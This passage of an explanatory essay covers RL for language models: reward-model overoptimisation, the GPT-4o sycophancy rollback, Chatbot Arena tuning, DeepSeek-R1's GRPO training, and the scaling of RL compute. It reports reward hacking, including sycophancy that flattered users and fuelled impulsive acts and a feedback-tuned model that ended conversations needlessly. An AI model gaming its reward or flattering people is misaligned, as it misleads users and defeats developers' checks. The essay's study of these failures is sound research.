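The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.5 and reaches zero at d = 12.2. RL also moves much further from the initial policy to achieve the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher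 peak.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Many fitted curves are never tested beyond the data used to choose them.

The researchers attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. As optimisation continues, the policy writes answers less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Independent errors that followed a bell curve would not have made the gold score fall.

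### What moves the peak

A larger reward model makes β smaller, so the gold score peaks higher and later. More comparisons also help, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, while collecting four times as many helped substantially.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring for developers who train ever larger models, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

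The KL penalty, though widely used, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Its effect was like stopping training early, so a developer still has to know when to stop. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the RL example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 points to a peak of 1.8. The paper did not test this prediction, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

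Later work has reproduced the basic pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on human choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. The RL curve fitted these scores well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

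Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement a given amount of preference data can support grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

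This is because optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the best of a million draws is only somewhat better than the best of a thousand. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Doubling the gain achievable with 3,000 comparisons would take 3,000 to the fourth power, or 81 trillion.

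The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, which gives developers a rule for when to stop. Faster growth risks overoptimisation, and slower growth leaves some of the available gain unused. Developers can therefore learn something about the turning point from the amount of data, though not from the proxy score. But the theory assumes that they choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it does not rule out larger gains from new comparisons that target the policy's latest weaknesses.

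### When users supply the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that the gold-model experiments, which take the judge's choices as correct, leave out a further problem. People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still be a flawed proxy.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested a proxy of this kind on a working chat service. Users could react to a message with "Love", and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They then ran an *A/B test*, randomly assigning users to different versions of the chat model and comparing the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Versions trained with more weight on the predicted reactions received more Love reactions. But the most heavily optimised version also started ending conversations unnecessarily. The researchers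 found this by reading the answers, since the version looked like a success when judged by its reaction rate alone.

In a better-known case, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, within weeks of a change to ChatGPT's training. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour that researchers call *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers, which makes it a form of reward hacking.

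OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which reflect considerations such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

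Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company said the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish the weights or any scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence on the model's behaviour:

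- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for launch measured sycophancy.
- A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

The company launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem in early use, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

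The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they measured much the same thing. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. If training makes a model better at winning approval, it will do better in such tests whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent, and they were the only one of the three kinds of evidence that pointed to a problem.

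A larger reward model or more ratings would not have fixed this, although they would have in the gold-model experiment. A reward model trained on more ratings of the same kind would predict more accurately which answers users like at the moment of reading, including the flattering ones. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and stop launches over behavioural concerns even when A/B results look good. These measures all require evidence that is slower or more expensive to collect than a thumbs-up.

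The episode does not show that training on approval had stopped working altogether. OpenAI said thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company had changed several things at once and gone too far, and it reversed the update within days. But it had no score that it could have used to detect the problem in advance, and it discovered the extent of the problem only by releasing the model to the public.

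### Tuning for a leaderboard

Developers can also optimise for approval by choosing between finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using data on 2 million comparisons. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they rejected. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is in effect best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of answers.

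Some of the benefit is luck. When the team submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference to statistical noise, because the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. If the margins, roughly 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, the better of two identical copies will be overrated by about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 20.

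Both sides' estimates of the effect deserve some caution. Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the operators ignored the incentive to game the system by testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score.

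New votes correct for luck, but not for a style that appeals to voters. LMArena argues that any sizeable lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is right only if voters reliably prefer better answers.

Llama 4 gives some reason for doubt. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that it dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for presentation, such as length and formatting. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

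In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name. The gap between second and 32nd place shows how much tuning can change an approval score, but not whether the experimental model gave more accurate or useful answers. Adjusting for length and formatting would not remove an advantage gained by flattery.

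LMArena has since tightened its rules. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Its September 2025 policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025). These changes make it harder to benefit from luck or from a special version, but a developer can still tune its released model to please voters.

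Singh and colleagues tested how far such tuning carries over to other work. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared the copies with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
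|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes on the live site. MMLU is also a limited check, because a model can become much better at writing helpful answers without learning anything that helps it in a multiple-choice exam. People would have to check the content of the answers to tell whether they had become more useful.

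## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewards for correct maths answers, and what carries over to other work

A program that checks a maths answer against a key gives the same mark whether or not anyone likes the wording. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training with rewards of this kind, and no human solutions to imitate, had produced R1-Zero, a model that beat the average contestant in a difficult maths competition. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), was later published in Nature.

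Researchers agree that R1-Zero got much better at competition problems, but they disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They also disagree about how much it helps with work that has no answer key.

### Marking answers against each other

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually show a pre-trained model worked examples before they begin RL. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They gave the model only a template that asked for its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers.

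Each training step used 32 questions and went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
2. A program scored every answer. It compared maths answers with the key and ran code against tests. Answers also earned credit for following the template.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
4. It made the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

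This method is called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The strength and direction of the push on each answer depend on its *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

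| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. With groups of 16, a problem the model solves 10% of the time yields at least one correct answer in 81% of groups, compared with 15% for a problem it solves 1% of the time.

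GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so if the model takes a wrong turn, notices and recovers, training reinforces the wrong turn along with the recovery. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is designed to be more precise. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is hard when the model may still revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a maths test with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting and nearly as well after careful tuning, so the main benefit of GRPO is that it needs less computation and is easier to run.

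The team used a very small KL penalty and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point over a long run. With a learned reward model, this would invite overoptimisation, but an answer key is just as accurate for unusual answers as for ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large runs, and gave this as a reason not to use them for reasoning tasks.

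### What R1-Zero gained

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 30 problems from 2024, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from about 5 problems solved to about 23. When the team took the most common of the model's 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%.

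The training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions in its RL data, covering maths, code, science and logic. The questions and answer keys had to come from people or existing websites, but nobody had to read the model's answers.

The AIME score is a fairly good measure of how well a model solves competition problems, but a weaker measure of mathematical reasoning, since a faulty argument can still produce the correct number. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to check automatically, so the answer key covers only part of what mathematicians do.

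R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" before going back over a step. Length and self-correction were not directly rewarded, but longer answers were more often right, so training reinforced them. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computing power on each answer, which is needed every time someone uses the model. DeepSeek noted that the finished version still sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions.

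### What the answer key left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard for people to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at general questions. Apart from the credit for following the template, its reward did not depend on readability, consistent language or skill at these other tasks.

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in several stages and tested it after each stage. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both test open-ended chat, with another model marking the answers.

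| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on checkable questions only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | RL on checkable questions | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | Examples of reasoning and of other work | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | RL with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

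The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most useful comparison because it shows how RL on checkable questions changed a model that could already hold a conversation. The AIME score rose by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose by about 6 and Arena-Hard fell by about 4. The last stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, produced large gains in chat and a small one in maths.

The chat gains in that last stage probably overstate how much R1 improved. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had another of its models compare pairs of answers, using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. R1 was therefore trained on judgements similar to those Arena-Hard used to score it. DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

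Making the model pleasant to use lowered its performance on some tests. A reward for sticking to one language reduced performance slightly. R1 scored a little higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, but lower on a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%).

### Sharpening or new ability

Guo and colleagues write that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Their base model was trained on a great deal of maths and code, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. RL may therefore have mostly taught R1-Zero to do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally.

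In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on other models by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it within k attempts.

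Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 2% to 50%. With 256 attempts at each problem (pass@256), the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model would still solve only one. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 is closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

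The team compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

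Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and kept back 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
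| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The share of unseen problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five points. Single-attempt scores on practised and unseen problems rose together until step 150. After that, the score on practised problems rose by another 16 points and the score on unseen problems by only 3, so a training curve based on the practised problems would overstate the improvement. This gap appeared even though the answer key was accurate, probably because the model was learning its 2,000 practice problems instead of learning maths.

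The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, because a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a whole number correctly. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved. The evidence from the AIME is thinner, with valid reasoning for five of six problems. Programming is a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. The pattern there was similar. On one batch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved.

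Their results are better evidence that RL failed to widen the range of problems the models could solve than that it made the models worse. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model on the unseen problems at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The losses were small in the shorter runs and grew with longer training.

The runs were also much smaller than DeepSeek's. The 450-step run used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and the researchers did not test R1-Zero in the same way. They left open whether much longer training could make a model surpass its base model. In one experiment, having the model write 32 answers to each practice question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's.

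Later evidence is mixed. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that RL on maths improved a 4-billion-parameter model's results on 90 AIME problems from three years, at every number of attempts up to 32. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, since their base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained ones. Some models improve even when researchers assign rewards at random, which fits the view that training brings out existing ability.

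The distinction between sharpening and new ability is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will get all five right once in 100,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss the ability. If RL on shorter problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but for practical purposes the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

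The model needs the shorter problems first for this to work, because it would almost never earn a reward on the full problem. A planned order of difficulty is called a *curriculum*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL with a curriculum can improve a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. If that is right, the limits that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to the choice of practice problems.

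### Why sharpening is still worth a lot

Even pure sharpening can make a model far more useful. A base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. After RL, the first attempt is more likely to be correct, and the user no longer needs an answer key to pick it out. Developers who have an answer key during training can therefore pass some of its benefit on to people who don't have one.

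There is also plenty of room for such gains. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, the trained models solved 24% to 28% of unseen problems on one attempt, while the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. Better training could in principle eliminate this gap of more than 40 points without teaching the model anything new, though none of the six algorithms came close.

If sharpening is all that RL does, however, it cannot sustain fast progress indefinitely. Developers would eventually need better base models, and pre-training those takes increasing amounts of data and compute. Yue and colleagues found that a model's range did widen when it was trained on a stronger model's output. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. This is a cheap way to improve small models, but it cannot by itself advance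 the most capable ones, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

### From maths to other questions with answers

The optimistic argument depends on gains on checkable work carrying over to other work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. One version was trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other was trained using RL, with feedback only on whether its final answers were right. They then tested both versions on maths, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and science, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

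| Average score on four tests | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the RL average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both versions improved greatly at maths, but imitation made the model worse at simpler tasks, while RL made it better at them. The researchers found the same pattern in more than 20 models released by other teams, though those models also differed in many other ways.

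RL seems to do less damage because it changes the model less. A model trained by imitation has to match another model's wording token by token, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so most of its behaviour stays the same. When Huan and colleagues looked at which words had become more likely after RL, they found many logical connectives such as "but" and "so". After imitation, the changes were more widespread, and many were irrelevant to the task.

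The averages overstate how broadly the gains carried over. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Both imitation-trained versions improved even more on that test, so the untrained model may have scored badly mostly because it did not respond in the expected way. On the other three tests, scores rose by 15 points in science, 11 in programming and 3 in health care questions. Among the simpler tasks, most of the gain came from one test of conversational questions, and the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

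Huan and colleagues also calculate a *transferability index*, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in maths. For RL it is about 80% for other reasoning and 29% for the simpler tasks. Relative gains give great weight to tests with very low starting scores. Without the planning test, the figure for other reasoning would be about 15%, and without the conversational questions, the figure for the simpler tasks would be about 5%. Maths training did help elsewhere, but typically much less than it helped in maths.

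These tests all have right answers, so they show gains carrying over from one kind of checkable work to another. That is useful to a developer who has answer keys for maths but not for chemistry. The tests provide little evidence of whether the gains also carry over to writing a good report or choosing a sensible research question.

### From answer keys to open-ended requests

The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* bear more directly on this question because they include requests that have no reference answer. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward.

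| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answers checked by a model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths problems with an answer key produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that came from training directly on chat requests, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. Both are sizeable shares for a model that had practised only competition problems.

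Training on more questions with known answers did not close the rest of the gap. The researchers also tested a model of the same size that another team had trained on 46 times as many such questions, from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. A second judge, from a different company, gave lower scores to all the models it re-marked, but chat training still came out well ahead. Chat training also led by a wide margin when the researchers repeated the main comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model.

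Gains carried over at least as well in the other direction. Training on chat requests, with no answer key, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on maths. The researchers suggest that a good reward model may already recognise correct reasoning to some extent. It may also be that almost any competent RL helps a raw pre-trained model use what it has already learned. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4, most of the way to the level reached with 5,000.

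If so, some of the apparent transfer from maths to chat comes from a model learning to give orderly answers, and developers can get that benefit only once. DeepSeek's results support this reading, because RL on checkable questions did little to raise the chat scores of R1-Dev1, which had already learned to converse from examples. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two projects used very different models and training data, and both relied for chat scores on model judges that can reward style as well as substance.

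The practical lesson for developers is to train on both maths and chat. The 4-billion-parameter model got its best MATH500 score, 83.2, when it trained first on maths with an answer key and then on chat with a reward model. It also scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The order matters, because when the team trained on chat first, the maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. But this recipe still needs a proxy for open-ended quality, with all the problems of approval scores.

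### Whether harder-to-measure skills follow the same curve

The disagreement over transfer sharpened in June 2026. Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". In posts that month, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that progress carries over more weakly to work that is hard to measure, and may plateau at a lower level there.

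Anthropic's main evidence came from its own staff's use of its coding agent. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer was not sure what a solution would look like, the agent's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many employees also thought code from its model Claude had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about as good. The company expects that research judgement may improve too, just as models learned to explain jokes and solve riddles after initially failing.

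This is good evidence that models have improved at loosely specified engineering, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check. In one of Anthropic's examples of an open-ended task, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix. The engineer had given almost no instructions, but the result was easy to verify. The success rates also depend on another Claude model's judgement of whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. They don't show how much of the improvement carried over from other training and how much came from practice on similar tasks.

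A shared curve would not rule out a lower plateau either. Suppose two skills follow S-shaped curves, one levelling off at 100% and the other at 60%, and both scores double every four months early on. While both are far from their limits, the weaker skill looks like the stronger one delayed by about three months. The difference becomes visible only when the weaker skill starts to slow down. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that more data and compute might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

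On carry-over, the controlled experiments fit Ord's view better. Training on questions with answer keys helped with open-ended requests, but less than training on those requests directly, and adding more checkable questions did not close the gap. Anthropic could still be right about the curve, because developers don't have to rely on carry-over if they can find usable proxies for the harder work and train on them.

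### One research task over three years

The test of 12 models on a single research task shows how progress on harder work can go unnoticed. Each model had three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. In the experiment, a small network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A working version needs both the judge and the game, in which the players search ahead for their best moves.

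GPT-3.5 set up a digit classifier correctly but failed at other parts of the task. GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders where the difficult code should have been. The reasoning model o1 was the first to build a genuine version of the search and the debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts substantially succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

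Counting how many of the 14 requirements each model met showed this progress, but pass-or-fail grading hid most of it until GPT-5. People who judge models by whether their research ideas are good enough to use may be missing similar progress now.

One task can show that this happens, but not how often. The experiment had a published description and a known correct result, so someone could write down the requirements. Nobody can do that for a research idea whose value will become clear only in several years. The models also differed in size, data and every stage of training, so the test cannot show whether RL on checkable problems caused the improvement.

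Partial progress can also be useless. In some of the later attempts, the code left out a single minus sign on the lying player's turns, so both players worked towards the same goal and there was no debate to study. A scorer could give such a program credit for nearly everything else, although its results would be worthless to a researcher.

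## From o1 to o3: what more reinforcement learning buys and what it needs

With o1 and o3, OpenAI showed that scores on hard problems keep rising as a developer uses more compute for RL. The two models are also the main evidence for the objection from diminishing returns, because each further gain took a multiple of the compute used for the last one. RL on this scale also needs many tasks that can be scored automatically, and by 2025 AI companies were buying them from a new industry.

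### Training longer and thinking longer

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showing the model's accuracy on the AIME, the competition on which DeepSeek later tested R1-Zero. One plots accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the other against *inference compute*, the compute the finished model uses to think about each question. Accuracy rises smoothly on both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points.

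A developer pays for RL once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model answers a question. Inference compute can be used for extra attempts as well as longer thinking. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%. Letting a trained scoring model choose from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%, but took about a thousand times as much compute per problem as a single attempt.

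When OpenAI announced o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and inference by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains (OpenAI, 2025).

The company also reported some checks that were less like the training rewards. Human trainers compared answers from o1-preview, an early version, with GPT-4o's on open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. The gains therefore extended to practical work, but a 20% reduction is modest for ten times the compute, and some of it may be due to o3's training in using tools such as web search.

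### Ord's calculation

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used the slopes of OpenAI's lines to compare the two kinds of spending. The calculation goes as follows:

1. On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds similar slopes for other reasoning models and for ARC-AGI-1, a test made of abstract puzzles.
2. On the RL chart, 100 times more compute raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. The line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.
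3. A chart from the o3 launch video covers four tenfold increases in RL compute, three from o1's training and one from o3's. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, which roughly confirms the second step.
4. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Two outside estimates put the inference equivalent of such a step at about 1,000 times, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would take six, or 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

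The first three steps are reasonable readings of the charts, with some rounding. Taken literally, the o1 figures imply that the 60-point rise needs about 4,300 times the RL compute, and the o3 figures imply about 7,400 times. As a cross-check, if ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference, o3 should match o1 using about a third of the tokens, and it does on the chart Ord examined.

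The fourth step is much weaker, and Ord calls it an educated guess. One of the outside estimates comes from a 2021 study of board games and the other from 2023, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. Small changes in the assumptions also change the answer a lot, because they change the number of tenfold increases. If a GPT generation were worth 100 times more inference instead of 1,000 times, the answer would fall from a million to 10,000.

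The gains from longer thinking also depend on RL. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with the reasoning model probably derived from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which RL had made productive. A comparison of slopes leaves out this contribution from RL, though the extra thinking would have helped much less without it.

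### When the cheap gains end

Even on Ord's figures, RL at first improved models for little extra compute, because it started from almost nothing. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total, assuming pre-training takes 100 units.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.09 times |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8 times |
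| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,100 to 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The improvement is about the same in each row, roughly 15 points on the AIME in the middle of the range. In the first row it takes 9% more training compute, while getting the same improvement from longer thinking would triple the compute needed for every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

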